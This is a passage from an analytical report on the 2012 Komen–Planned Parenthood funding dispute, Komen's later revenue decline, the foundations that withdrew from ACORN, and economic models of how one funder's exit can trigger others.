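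On Thursday Brinker held a conference call with reporters and gave a different main reason. She said Komen was phasing out "pass-through" grants, which pay one organization to send women to another. Planned Parenthood examined women and referred them for mammograms, and Komen would rather fund clinics that did the mammograms themselves. She said the investigation was only part of the explanation, according to KFF Health News' *As Komen Defends Itself, Planned Parenthood Rakes In Substitute Funds*.

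She was right that Planned Parenthood did not provide mammograms. PolitiFact checked the same claim in Handel's book, and Planned Parenthood confirmed it (Davis, 2012, *Karen Handel seeks to set the record straight on Komen, Planned Parenthood*). Paying a mammogram provider directly also avoids paying a middleman.

But Planned Parenthood is useful as a middleman for women who have no regular doctor. In Connecticut, Komen gave it $160,000 over six years, which helped provide more than 950 mammograms, according to Planned Parenthood of Southern New England's *Komen Reverses Decision to Defund Planned Parenthood* (2012). Komen had said that in some areas a Planned Parenthood clinic was the best or only local place for breast care.

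The mammogram argument might have persuaded some people if Komen had started with it. But Komen made it after two days of criticism and a different explanation from the spokeswoman, so it looked like an excuse. It also made the rule on investigations seem unnecessary, since Komen could have ended pass-through grants without mentioning Congress.

### Who objected

On Tuesday evening the story was among the most discussed topics on Twitter. Some people praised Komen, and others vowed never to give to it again. Patrick Hurd, who ran Planned Parenthood in southeastern Virginia, told the AP that he was "reeling". His wife had taken part in several Komen races and was being treated for breast cancer.

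Two Democrats in Congress condemned the decision that night, and by Thursday 26 senators had signed a letter asking Komen to reconsider. The American Association of University Women dropped a Race for the Cure from its student conference, according to TheBlaze's *Backlash After Komen Cancer Charity Cuts Grants to Planned Parenthood* (2012).

Press accounts describe the volume of social media comment without measuring it. Protesters on Twitter used the hashtags #standwithpp and #shameonkomen, and most comments on Komen's Facebook page seemed critical. The activist group MoveOn delivered a petition with 832,000 signatures to Komen's headquarters on February 7, according to The Baylor Lariat's *Komen exec resigns over Planned Parenthood drama* (2012). Komen had already reversed its decision by then, so the petition's final size is weak evidence of how many people had signed before the reversal.

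All seven Komen affiliates in California publicly opposed the decision and said they were working to keep grant decisions local. The Arkansas affiliate's board complained that headquarters had acted "without input from affiliates" and wanted Komen to wait until an investigation was complete. The affiliate in Aspen, Colorado, said it would defy the rule and keep funding its local clinic, as Crary reported. Carrie Kovalick, communications manager of Komen's Triangle affiliate in North Carolina, resigned. She welcomed the reversal but did not plan to return, according to WRAL's *Komen drops plan to cut Planned Parenthood grants*.

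### How much Planned Parenthood raised

Backlash giving, meaning donations to an organization because someone has attacked or defunded it, began within hours. Planned Parenthood announced running totals as donations came in, so accounts of the dispute give very different figures.

| Date of report | Total | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, February 1 | More than $400,000 | 6,000 donors in the first 24 hours |
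| Thursday, February 2 | About $900,000 (sum of the three amounts) | The $400,000, a $250,000 gift from the Lee and Amy Fikes Foundation in Dallas, and a $250,000 pledge from New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg |
| Friday, February 3, with news of the reversal | Over $900,000 | Probably the same three amounts |
| Friday, February 3, Planned Parenthood's own statement | More than $3 million | Three days of gifts from thousands of people |

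The first figure comes from Crary (2012), in *Planned Parenthood loses Komen foundation grants, receives new donations*, and the last from Planned Parenthood (2012). The average gift on the first day was about $67. Bloomberg promised to match new donations up to $250,000. The Fikes Foundation said the "far right" had successfully pressured Komen, according to International Business Times. Another cancer charity, LiveStrong, contributed $100,000 to Planned Parenthood, according to Christianity Today.

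The $3 million would have replaced Komen's grants for more than four years at the 2011 rate. But the money was restricted, because Planned Parenthood put it in a breast health fund and promised to spend all of it on exams, diagnostic services and education.

Stearns, an opponent, also cited the money in arguing that Planned Parenthood clearly didn't need Komen and should learn to do without its $487 million a year in public funding too, according to The Washington Times (2012).

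### Why Komen gave way

On Thursday afternoon Brinker told reporters that Komen would not reconsider, but on Friday morning it reversed its decision. She also said on Thursday that donations to Komen had increased since Tuesday. If so, an immediate loss of income can't explain the reversal, although Komen had good reason to fear a later loss.

Pressure from its affiliates is the most likely reason Komen reversed. Headquarters could ignore angry strangers on Twitter, but it depended on affiliates to run its races and could not enforce a rule they refused to apply. Some affiliates were already preparing for spring races. The Phoenix affiliate e-mailed 70,000 supporters that it was urging headquarters to back down, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Komen vs. Planned Parenthood Fallout Will Make Cancer Group Work Harder* (2012). Komen's corporate sponsors stayed, but a few of its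 large donors said they would stop giving.

According to Handel's book, corporate donors and members of Congress also made threats during the three days. She opposed the reversal internally and thought Komen would have been better off if it had "stayed the course", according to Talking Points Memo's *Komen Foundation VP Karen Handel Led Decision To Defund Planned Parenthood*. Dan Germain, who ran a fundraising software company, partly agreed. He told the Chronicle that Komen had alienated people on both sides but might have won new supporters among opponents of Planned Parenthood if it had held firm. Komen's contributions fell by 22 percent the following year, according to TheBlaze's *Susan G. Komen for the Cure Contributions Plummet After Planned Parenthood Controversy* (2014), but that figure doesn't show how much of the damage came from ending the funding and how much from reversing the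 decision.

Komen misjudged the reaction partly because it had heard mostly from opponents of the grants, who had complained for at least seven years. Supporters had no reason to write to Komen while the grants continued, so Komen did not see their support until it decided to end them.

Handel later said, "Politics had not been in the equation for us." That is hard to reconcile with Hammarley's account of officials studying the public reaction, or with an internal memo on how employees should answer if asked whether Komen was giving in to the Catholic Church. Komen seems to have expected the accusation but not the scale of the anger.

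### What the reversal promised

In its February 3 statement, Komen apologized for decisions that had "cast doubt upon our commitment" to saving women's lives. Brinker still denied that Komen had changed its criteria for political reasons or to penalize Planned Parenthood. Komen also made two commitments in the statement.

First, Komen would amend the rule so that an investigation would disqualify a grantee only if it was "criminal and conclusive in nature and not political." Stearns's inquiry was neither criminal nor finished, so it would no longer disqualify Planned Parenthood. The new wording left Komen to decide which investigations were political.

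Second, Komen would continue to fund existing grants and "preserve their eligibility to apply for future grants". Continuing the existing grants conceded very little, because Komen had always intended to honor them. Planned Parenthood could apply again, but Komen did not promise to approve its applications.

The statement also did not address Brinker's objection to pass-through grants. When reporters asked about this on Friday, Komen replied that it was moving toward "outcomes-based granting" but that this did not rule out pass-through grantees. Komen said Planned Parenthood's grants were active "for the time being" and that the affiliates would make the decisions in their own communities, according to PBS NewsHour's *Questions Linger About Komen's Commitment to Planned Parenthood* (2012). Returning the decision to the affiliates was probably the most important concession, since many of them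 had wanted to keep funding Planned Parenthood all along.

Anti-abortion groups said Komen's statement was not conclusive, according to Vatican Radio (2012), and SIECUS, a sex-education group that supported Planned Parenthood, pointed out that it did not guarantee any grants. Planned Parenthood's president, Cecile Richards, accepted the statement at once and thanked Komen for having "clarified its grantmaking criteria".

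### Was Komen bullied?

Each side accused the other of bullying. Richards used the word on the first day, when she said Komen had given in to anti-abortion activists. Handel resigned on February 7, declined a severance package and put the accusation in the title of her book.

Handel said Komen had politely told Planned Parenthood in December that it would not consider further requests. According to WORLD's *'A disgrace'*, Planned Parenthood then had weeks to prepare a "pre-meditated" campaign that was "nothing short of a shakedown". Handel told Christianity Today's Melissa Steffan that Komen had been arranging the change so that no woman would lose services, and that Planned Parenthood set out to destroy Komen over a trivial sum. She said anti-abortion groups had only told people where Komen's money went and let them decide for themselves.

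Planned Parenthood may well have prepared, since it had the warning and had a fundraising appeal running almost immediately. Ruse also suggested that Komen's support mattered more to Planned Parenthood than the money because it helped the organization present itself as a health care provider. That motive fits the small sum involved.

But Planned Parenthood did not control Komen's affiliates, and Williams had resigned before any campaign began. Handel's contrast between the two sides also unfairly favors her own. Abortion opponents had compiled lists of Komen affiliates, urged people to write to headquarters and withdrawn sponsorship. Planned Parenthood's supporters used much the same methods, but there were more of them and they acted within one week.

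Handel has a stronger complaint about how people treated her. She described "vile" messages on her Facebook page and Komen's, and said that Richards never told supporters to stop. Komen's mistakes also made the three days worse. According to Ruse, while preparing the announcement Komen hired a communications firm that also worked for Planned Parenthood.

### Komen's grants to Planned Parenthood after 2012

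In fiscal 2016, eight Komen affiliates were still funding screening and education at Planned Parenthood clinics through eight grants worth about $363,290, according to Susan G. Komen's *Planned Parenthood Statement*. The clinics examined women and referred them for mammograms, which the grants usually paid for too. Komen was therefore still making the kind of pass-through grant that Brinker had said it wanted to phase out.

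The total was 47 percent below the $680,000 that at least 19 Planned Parenthood affiliates received in 2011. Komen had also shrunk, from 122 affiliates to about 100, and from more than 1,900 community grantees to almost 1,300 local programs. That decline of roughly a third in programs probably accounts for much, but not all, of the drop in Planned Parenthood's grants. Some Komen affiliates may have quietly become more cautious, and some clinics may have stopped applying. The Phoenix clinic had not applied for several years even before the dispute.

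## What did leaving cost the funders who left?

Komen had been giving Planned Parenthood about $680,000 a year. In the year after it tried to stop, its income from donors and fundraising events fell by $78 million. The foundations that left ACORN drew some harsh criticism, but none of them reported losing money over it.

### Komen's first year

The dispute happened two months before Komen's financial year ended in March 2012, so most of its effect on races and sponsorship came in the next year. Contributions, including corporate sponsorship, fell 22 percent, from about $164 million in the year to March 2012 to $128 million in the year to March 2013, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Komen sees huge drop in donations after dispute*. Revenue from the Race for the Cure and the three-day walks fell 19 percent, from about $258 million to $208 million. In the summer of 2013, Komen announced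 that it would cancel half of the three-day walks planned for 2014 because fewer people were taking part.

Those figures seem to include donated goods and services, mostly free advertising for the races. Excluding these donations, Komen's income from contributions, sponsorships and entry fees fell from $348 million to $270 million, also a 22 percent drop, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2014). Unrestricted income, which Komen could spend on anything, fell by $100 million.

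Komen's losses had begun within months. Its affiliates held 56 one-day races in the first part of 2012, and contributions to many of them were down 20 to 30 percent or more, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Komen CEO's Resignation Only Makes Critics Angrier* (2012). The three-day walk in Boston that July raised $3.2 million, a third less than the year before, and Cleveland's raised 24 percent less.

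### How much of the loss came from the dispute?

Komen was already losing income. Its overall revenue fell 9 percent in the year to March 2012, the first fall in at least six years, and race revenue fell 5 percent, according to The NonProfit Times' *The Race For Revenue* (2013). The dispute can't explain much of the drop, because affiliates had held fewer than a dozen of their 133 races for 2012 by the end of that March. Andrea Rader, a Komen spokeswoman, said fundraising had been weak across the nonprofit world in 2011.

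The earlier trend explains less than half of the later loss. If Komen's income had fallen by another 9 percent in the year to March 2013, it would have been about $317 million, but Komen received $47 million less. That gap is nearly 70 times the annual grants to Planned Parenthood, though it is a crude estimate of what the dispute cost Komen because it assumes that nothing else worsened the decline.

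The heads of Komen's affiliates disagreed about how much of the decline the dispute had caused. In Oregon, where participation and revenue at two races both fell by about 19 percent, Thomas Bruner blamed the dispute for almost all of it. Michelle Ostrander in Denver reported only a slight decrease and thought the economy was the main reason. Robin Prothro in Maryland saw revenue from her October race drop by at least a third. She suspected that the dispute was one reason but couldn't separate it from the economy, or from people growing tired of asking their friends for money.

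The best local evidence comes from Komen's Puget Sound affiliate in Seattle. Besides its own race, the affiliate benefited from 133 events run by other groups. After the dispute, 22 of them did not renew, compared with seven or eight in a normal year. The affiliate judged that 15 had clearly left because of the national decision, which closely matches the increase. Donations also fell among the events that stayed. The affiliate's race in June 2012 drew 8,500 people, 35 percent fewer than in 2010, though some of that decline may predate the dispute. Its gala in March 2012, weeks after the dispute, sold out and raised more than the previous year's. Jim Clune, who handled the affiliate's communications, thought it had kept the people who knew it and lost those who saw only "this big pink thing".

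In the year to March 2012, half of Komen's affiliates reported higher race revenue and half reported lower. In later accounts, four out of five reported a fall, and the average fall was about 15 percent, according to The NonProfit Times' *Komen Race Revenue Limping Along*. Komen's decline was far worse than that of most other charities. Revenue at the 30 largest American fundraising event series fell by $44 million, or 2.6 percent, in 2013, and Komen's two series lost $35.5 million, about four-fifths of the total.

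The dispute may not explain the second year's decline. The only other series in the top 30 to fall as steeply in 2013 was the breast-cancer walk run by the Avon Foundation, which had no part in the Planned Parenthood dispute. Perhaps the public was losing interest in breast-cancer walks, or perhaps Komen's troubles put people off the cause in general. Komen also faced other criticism in August 2012, when two Dartmouth professors argued in the British Medical Journal that it used misleading statistics to exaggerate the benefits of mammograms.

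The dispute probably caused most of Komen's loss in the first year, when affiliates could name events and donors they had lost because of it. The dispute's share of later losses is much harder to estimate.

### Who paid for it inside Komen

In August 2012 Komen announced that Nancy Brinker would step down as chief executive and that its president, Liz Thompson, and two board members were also leaving. The leaders of the New York and Oregon affiliates and several senior executives at headquarters had already left.

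Komen may have meant the changes to calm donors before the autumn, when affiliates had more than 80 events scheduled, but they angered some donors because Brinker was to keep her seat on the national board and chair its executive committee. Eve Ellis, a former board member of the New York affiliate who had given and helped raise $250,000, started a petition to remove her. "She has given herself a promotion," Ellis told the Chronicle. The feminist writer Gloria Steinem signed the petition. Mark Lipton, a management professor who coaches retiring founders, warned that Komen would struggle to recruit good successors while Brinker stayed.

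Brinker remained chief executive for another ten months, until Komen named Judith Salerno as her successor in June 2013. Brinker then became "Founder and Chair, Global Strategy", according to Susan G. Komen (2013). Thompson received $269,622 in severance, The NonProfit Times reported, which alone equals about 40 percent of Komen's annual grants to Planned Parenthood.

Komen's other grantees lost far more than Planned Parenthood had been receiving. Komen's spending on awards and grants fell from $119.0 million in the year to March 2013 to $87.5 million the following year, according to Susan G. Komen's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplementary Information*. Breast screening grants, which are part of that total, fell by a third, from $48.7 million to $32.8 million. That $15.9 million cut is more than 20 times what Planned Parenthood had been receiving. General and administrative spending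 rose by $3.9 million over the same period.

Komen's large reserves allowed it to shrink gradually. It held $358 million in cash and investments in March 2014, and its net assets grew that year because it had cut spending faster than its income fell. A charity with ACORN's finances would not have survived a loss on this scale.

### Did Komen recover?

By January 2014, Komen's officials were describing the charity as stabilizing, according to The Cancer Letter's *Komen Officials Say Charity is Stabilizing Despite 22 Percent Drop in Contributions*. The financial year, then almost over, ended with a further fall of 15 percent. Affiliates held races in 138 cities that year, two more than the year before, so the average race raised less.

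The table shows income from contributions, sponsorships and entry fees, excluding donated goods. The recent figures come from Susan G. Komen's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* and the equivalent reports for other years.

| Year to March | Income | Change since 2011 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $367 million | | Nonprofit Quarterly |
| 2012 | $348 million | −5% | Nonprofit Quarterly |
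| 2013 | $270 million | −26% | Susan G. Komen |
| 2014 | $228 million | −38% | Susan G. Komen |
| 2020 | $130 million | −64% | Susan G. Komen |
| 2021 | $77 million | −79% | Susan G. Komen |
| 2024 | $100 million | −73% | Susan G. Komen |
| 2025 | $104 million | −72% | Susan G. Komen |

Komen never regained its old income, even before allowing for inflation. Its income was lowest in 2021, which covers the first year of the pandemic, when large races were hardly possible. It has partly recovered since, to less than a third of its 2011 level. Komen held its three-day walk in 14 cities in the year to March 2014 and in four in the year to March 2025.

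Tax filings cover the years the table skips. The affiliates' combined revenue fell every year from 2011 to 2020, from $182.9 million to $67.7 million, according to ProPublica's *Susan G Komen Breast Cancer Foundation Inc*. In the first year after the dispute it fell 17 percent, while revenue at headquarters, which had made the decision, fell 26 percent, according to ProPublica's *Susan G Komen Breast Cancer Foundation*. Headquarters' revenue then leveled off at around $120 million a year from 2014 to 2016 before dropping to $70.3 million in 2017.

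The affiliates were still losing 11 percent of their revenue in the year to March 2020, which a three-day quarrel can't by itself explain. The quarrel may have started a decline that then sustained itself, since walkers recruit friends and collect money from relatives, and a team captain who quits takes the team along. But race fundraising was also getting harder, and Komen had relied on it more than most charities did. Bruner thought race fundraising was not a sustainable model "Planned Parenthood or no Planned Parenthood".

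Komen's affiliates had little control over how much the dispute hurt them. Headquarters had planned to let Denver keep its Planned Parenthood grant, but Denver's race revenue still fell from $5.86 million in the year to March 2012 to $4.13 million two years later, if the two sources count it the same way. New York's fell from $11.62 million to $6.83 million. In fiscal 2021 Komen began merging its affiliates into headquarters, saying this would improve service and efficiency. By March 2024 none of them was a separate organization.

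### The foundations that left ACORN

The people who criticized ACORN's funders were mostly its friends and former leaders. In 2010, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Pablo Eisenberg, the Georgetown fellow who had followed ACORN's crisis from the beginning, called the foundations "cowardly" for backing away "at just the wrong time". Wade Rathke also thought they had lacked courage. Drummond Pike, who had covered the Rathke family's debt, was still angry years later. In an essay on a blog about the history of philanthropy, he accused "progressive foundations" of abandoning ACORN and letting the Republicans kill it (Pike 2019).

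Eisenberg's charge of bad timing is partly fair to the funders who left after the videos. By then ACORN had new leaders and was partway through its reforms, and the inquiries into the videos had barely started. The charge is weaker against the funders who left in 2008, because they were reacting to an embezzlement that ACORN's managers had hidden. Pike and Rathke also had personal stakes in the story.

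No foundation seems to have lost income, staff or trustees over its decision. Nobody organized a boycott, and there was little to boycott. Some potential critics also needed the foundations' money. The director of ACORN's successor in California, for example, was planning to apply to Ford in 2010 and had good reason to be polite. Eisenberg, who wrote a column, and Rathke, who had already lost his job, could speak freely.

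Politicians also drew criticism. Four days after the Senate's vote on housing money, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Dropping Acorn* (2009) attacked Senate Democrats for one of their "most cowardly and irresponsible actions in a long time".

### Why the costs differed

Much of the difference comes from how each funder got its money. Even in the year to March 2014, after two years of losses, investments supplied only about 7 percent of Komen's revenue, and people who were angry with it could withhold money by skipping a race. Ford, Mott and the two Casey foundations are endowed, so the public could not put that kind of pressure on them.

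But several of the funders that left ACORN also depended on the public, and none of them reported a backlash. The Catholic Campaign for Human Development (CCHD) relies on parishioners, Bank of America on customers and the Service Employees International Union on its members' dues. So leaving doesn't hurt a funder that relies on donors unless those donors care about the grantee and want it to keep its grant.

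Komen and Planned Parenthood shared many supporters. Many were women who cared about women's health, and some had taken part in Komen's races. ACORN's members were low-income families, who were not a large part of any bank's business and had few ties to Ford. CCHD's donors gave it a reason to leave, because these parishioners had been hearing about voter fraud and embezzlement throughout the autumn of 2008, and more of them would probably have objected to a new grant to ACORN than to an end to its funding.

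ACORN's funders also had better grounds for leaving. They could cite a theft and its concealment, which even ACORN's defenders admitted, while Komen could cite only a congressman's unfinished inquiry. If Planned Parenthood had hidden an embezzlement from its board, Komen would probably have lost far fewer donors by leaving. We can't tell from two cases how much of the difference in outcome was due to where the funders got their money and how much to the quality of their reasons.

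### The costs of staying, leaving and reversing

Continuing to fund Planned Parenthood had cost Komen little money. Despite years of Catholic protests and the loss of a sponsor, its consolidated revenue grew by about 30 percent over the five years to March 2012, from $307 million to nearly $399 million, even though it fell in the last of those years. Revenue might have grown faster without the protests, but any such loss was too small to stand out in the accounts. The grants also created burdens that the accounts don't show, such as the staff time spent answering bishops, and these may have mattered more to Komen's leaders than the money did.

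It is hard to isolate what Komen lost by leaving, because its new policy was public for only three days. But the donors who are easiest to identify were angry about the cut, and even after Komen restored Planned Parenthood's eligibility, they stayed angry over what they had learned about Komen's leaders. Ellis had stopped giving. A breast-cancer survivor in New York who had taken part in every race there since 1991 withdrew her support in 2012.

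Komen lost the goodwill of people who had welcomed the cut when it reversed the decision. Brinker had told reporters that donations rose in the first two days, and some of those new donors presumably felt cheated by the reversal on the third day. Many opponents of abortion were already avoiding Komen, so it probably lost more future donors among them than existing ones. The reversal also made Komen look weak to both sides, because nothing about Planned Parenthood had changed since Tuesday. Keeping the cut, as Karen Handel had wanted, would probably have hurt Komen more, because more than half of its income came from races and walks, and many of the affiliates that ran the races opposed the cut.

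The endowed foundations had less to lose than Komen, whether they stayed or left. Staying with ACORN would have meant hostile coverage, questions from Congress and doubts among trustees about whether the money was safe. Leaving meant a few angry columns and did not fully end the hostile coverage. An endowed foundation loses no income by staying, so Ford and Mott could have waited for the investigations, whereas Komen depended on donors and could not. Because the foundations had so little to lose either way, even modest worries about politics or ACORN's accounts could decide whether they stayed.

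The Needmor Fund's return to ACORN in September 2008 is the closest parallel to Komen's reversal, and it caused no public trouble. It helped that hardly anyone outside ACORN was watching Needmor, that Needmor had only suspended its grants, and that it could point to ACORN's reforms as a reason for resuming them.

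## Does one funder's exit cause others?

ACORN's funders left close together. Most of the private funders probably reacted to the same bad news, and pressure from Congress in September 2009 probably moved some of them too. A foundation may also have left because another had, but none said so, and the timing of the exits isn't enough to show it.

Several funders can leave a grantee at about the same time for four reasons:

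- **Common shock:** a single piece of news moves several funders independently.
- **Informational cascade:** funders treat earlier exits as evidence about the grantee and follow them, even against their own information.
- **Funding run:** funders leave because they expect others to leave and the grantee to fail.
- **Official signal:** a ban, an investigation or a letter from a politician makes support illegal, risky or embarrassing.

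In cascades and runs, a funder leaves because of other funders, so both are forms of exit contagion. An official signal is contagion only when the government is a funder and its exit makes others leave. A common shock involves no contagion.

### How an informational cascade works

Two papers from 1992 explain how sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip. Suppose that 99 of the tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first. She goes to A. The second person's tip cancels out hers, so he falls back on the starting odds and also goes to A. He would have gone there whatever his tip was, so the third person learns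 nothing from his choice and is in the same position he was. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. The referee can't judge the paper perfectly, so the earlier rejection is a reason to reject it too, and a second rejection makes a third more likely. A grant application that two foundations have turned down faces the same difficulty. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, cites evidence that patients refuse good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them.

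The same reasoning applies to funders. Suppose that funders decide one after another whether to stay with a grantee, which is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each funder makes its own check, which gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. It can see what earlier funders decided but not what their checks found. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own check. If the grantee is in fact sound, the decisions go like this:

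1. The first funder follows its own check, so it wrongly leaves 30 percent of the time.
2. The second funder can infer what the first one found. If its own check disagrees, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own check. Its decision therefore reveals what it found too. Both funders leave 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), both stay 49 percent of the time, and they split 42 percent of the time.
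3. If both have left, the third funder knows of two bad findings. Even if its own check was good, the evidence is two to one against the grantee, so it leaves. Every later funder does the same, and none of these exits reveals anything new.
4. If the first two split, their findings cancel out and the third funder starts afresh.

The chance that the funders eventually abandon the sound grantee is 0.09 divided by 0.58, or 0.3²/(0.7² + 0.3²), which is about 16 percent.

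An individual funder errs less often in a cascade than it would by relying only on its own check, which would be wrong 30 percent of the time. But a cascade is more dangerous for the grantee. If ten funders each relied on their own checks, a sound grantee would lose three of them on average, and the chance of losing all ten would be about six in a million. In a cascade the funders make the same mistake together, so the grantee has an almost one in six chance of losing nearly all of them.

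Funders could avoid most of these mistakes by sharing their findings as well as their decisions. If 21 funders compared their findings and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time.

The 16 percent depends on how accurate the checks are and on what funders do when the evidence is balanced. In the 1992 model by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, people toss a coin when this happens, which makes mistakes more common because the second exit might result only from the toss. The table shows the chance that funders abandon a sound grantee under each rule.

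| How often each funder's check is right | Follows its own check when evidence is balanced | Tosses a coin when evidence is balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 37% |
| 70% | 16% | 25% |
| 80% | 6% | 14% |
| 90% | 1% | 6% |

The order in which funders decide matters too. If the first funder's check is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, the second funder should defer to the first even when its own check disagrees, and so should everyone after it. The whole group then relies on one check and abandons a sound grantee 29 percent of the time. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call people in the first funder's position "fashion leaders". They note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest. A grantee is most at risk when the funder with the best reputation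 for careful checking leaves first.

Bad publicity makes a cascade easier to start. Suppose a sound grantee attracts a damaging news story, and funders find it as persuasive as one unfavorable check on the grantee. A single exit is then enough to start a cascade, and the chance that funders abandon the grantee rises from 16 to 41 percent. A shock common to all funders, such as this story, can therefore combine with a cascade, which makes the two hard to separate afterwards.

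Cascades are also easy to break, because only the first few exits contain any information about the grantee, however many funders follow. If a favorable public report is as persuasive as one funder's own investigation, the next funder has reason to act on its own findings again. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real case from a village in New Mexico. The share of growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

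Foundation staff might also copy one another to protect their careers. Banerjee contrasts his model with one by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which people are rewarded for convincing a superior that they are right. A program officer, who recommends grants to a foundation's trustees, may find it easier to defend a mistake that other foundations also made. That officer might recommend ending a grant even without learning anything from the other exits. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001), a review of similar behavior among investors, also treats reputation and learning as separate influences.

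### How a funding run works

A run differs from a cascade in that funders doubt one another rather than the grantee. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard model of a run. A bank puts its depositors' money into long-term investments that it can sell early only at a loss, but it promises to repay depositors whenever they ask. Depositors who don't need their money yet do better by waiting if they expect the others to wait. If they expect the others to withdraw, they do better by withdrawing before the bank runs out of money. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so even a healthy bank can fail.

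Almost anything that changes depositors' expectations can start a run. Diamond and Dybvig's examples include a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and a negative government forecast.

A grant differs from a bank deposit because a funder usually can't take back money that the grantee has spent. A closer comparison is another example in the same paper, a company that depends on short-term loans. A lender may refuse to renew its loan because it expects the other lenders to refuse, even when the company could repay everyone if they all renewed. A grantee that depends on one-year grants needs renewals in much the same way.

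Suppose five funders each give $2 million a year to a grantee that fails if its income drops below $7 million. If one funder leaves, the grantee has $8 million and survives. If two leave, it has $6 million and fails, and the remaining funders have wasted much of their money. So once one funder has left, a funder that expects another to leave should leave too, even if it thinks the grantee is excellent and would have stayed if the others had.

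The first exit also makes the remaining funders less able to tolerate doubt about whether the others will stay. Suppose a funder gains as much from backing a grantee that survives as it loses from backing one that fails, and loses nothing by leaving. It should then stay if the grantee is more likely than not to survive. Before anyone leaves, it can accept a risk of up to 39 percent that each of the other four will go. After one exit, all three of the others must stay for the grantee to survive, so it can accept a risk of only 21 percent for each.

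A run should be easier to stop among five foundations than among thousands of depositors, because the foundations can talk to one another and agree to stay. They may also care what happens to the grantee. If a funder expects exactly one other to leave, it has a good reason to stay that a depositor lacks, since the grantee would not survive a second exit.

Diamond and Dybvig's main remedy is government deposit insurance. If depositors know they will get their money anyway, they have no reason to run, and in the simplest version of the model the government never has to pay. In the funders' example, a credible promise of $1 million would let the grantee survive two exits, and the promise alone might prevent the second.

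### How officials change funders' decisions

A government can start any of these processes. Funders may assume that an agency or a congressional committee knows more than they do and follow its lead. An investigation may also make funders expect others to leave, and so start a run.

Other official actions can end funding regardless of what funders believe. The ban on federal money for ACORN required agencies to stop funding it, even if their officials thought ACORN was sound. Komen's rule against funding organizations under investigation similarly let government officials cut off its grants by opening an investigation, although no law required Komen to have the rule.

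### What would tell the explanations apart?

The order in which funders leave is weak evidence that one exit caused another, since some funders decide faster than others. It helps to ask whether funders left without new information about the grantee, whether they left after a peer did, and whether they returned once investigators had cleared the grantee. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

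| Explanation | When funders leave | Why an individual funder leaves | What happens if investigators clear the grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shock | Soon after the news, whatever other funders do | The news worries it | It returns if it believes the finding |
| Informational cascade | After a few peers leave, even without new facts | It trusts its peers' judgment over its own favorable information | A modest amount of good news can bring funders back |
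| Funding run | After peers leave, if the grantee is close to failing | It fears paying for a grantee that will close | It returns only if enough others do, and if the grantee still exists |
| Official signal | After a ban, an investigation or political pressure | Officials can punish or embarrass it | It may wait until officials lift the ban or lose interest |

A funder's stated reason for leaving helps, but funders don't like to admit copying others or giving in to a politician. Board minutes or letters between funders would be better evidence. The strongest evidence of a cascade would be a funder that had checked the grantee, liked what it found, and still left after seeing others leave.

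### Applying the tests to ACORN

The embezzlement is enough to explain why the Catholic Campaign for Human Development (CCHD) and the Needmor Fund suspended their grants in the same month. Each then reviewed ACORN separately. Needmor resumed its funding, while CCHD, a far larger funder, ended its support permanently. If they had been copying each other, they would probably not have reached opposite decisions.

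Ford seems to have left some months after the theft became public. It may have been watching other funders, but it may also have been responding to worrying news that kept coming out, including Drummond Pike's offer to cover the stolen money and the two directors' lawsuit over ACORN's books. Ford said it left because of inadequate financial controls, a concern this news could have raised without any influence from other funders.

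The Annie E. Casey Foundation looks most like a funder that left because others did, since it stopped funding ACORN even though it was satisfied with how ACORN had used its grants. But its exit also looks like an ordinary decision not to renew a grant, and there is no evidence that other funders' exits influenced it.

It is harder to tell whether the videos or earlier exits led public bodies to leave ACORN in September 2009. Five videos came out in the same eight days as the first official exits, which began with the Census Bureau's and ended with the Georgia governor's. Each of these exits followed a new video, and all but the Census Bureau's also followed another public body's exit.

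No new video appeared until October 21. Bank of America suspended its work with ACORN Housing in late September, during this gap, so it is the best example of a funder leaving without new facts about ACORN. But members of Congress and reporters were already questioning the bank about ACORN, which probably influenced its decision or at least the timing. A large company can also easily take two weeks to react to a video, so the bank may have been responding late to the same videos as other funders.

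The federal cutoff clearly spread from Congress to the agencies, but the agencies had to obey the ban. Private foundations could decide for themselves, so the agencies' behavior is weak evidence of how foundations influence one another.

Some foundations did not follow others in withdrawing. The California Endowment was about to approve a new grant even after the votes in Congress, and ACORN said that Needmor had increased its support.

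It is hard to test whether funders would have returned once investigators cleared ACORN, because the first official finding on the videos came only weeks before ACORN decided to close. The only earlier chance to see this was after Scott Harshbarger's report, which found no pattern of intentional illegal conduct. Citibank and the Service Employees International Union had been waiting for the report, but neither seems to have returned.

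This counts somewhat against a pure cascade, because in a pure cascade modest good news should have brought at least some funders back. But Harshbarger's report also described serious management failures, which gave cautious funders a new reason to stay away. Congress renewed its ban the same month. The union and the bank may also have doubted by then that ACORN would survive.

ACORN was vulnerable to a run by its funders because it had almost nothing in reserve. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people can put off a decision, each has a reason to wait and learn from whoever decides first. The funders who formed a network to monitor ACORN's reforms, without paying for them, may have been waiting for this reason. But the evidence includes no funder that left because it expected the others to leave.

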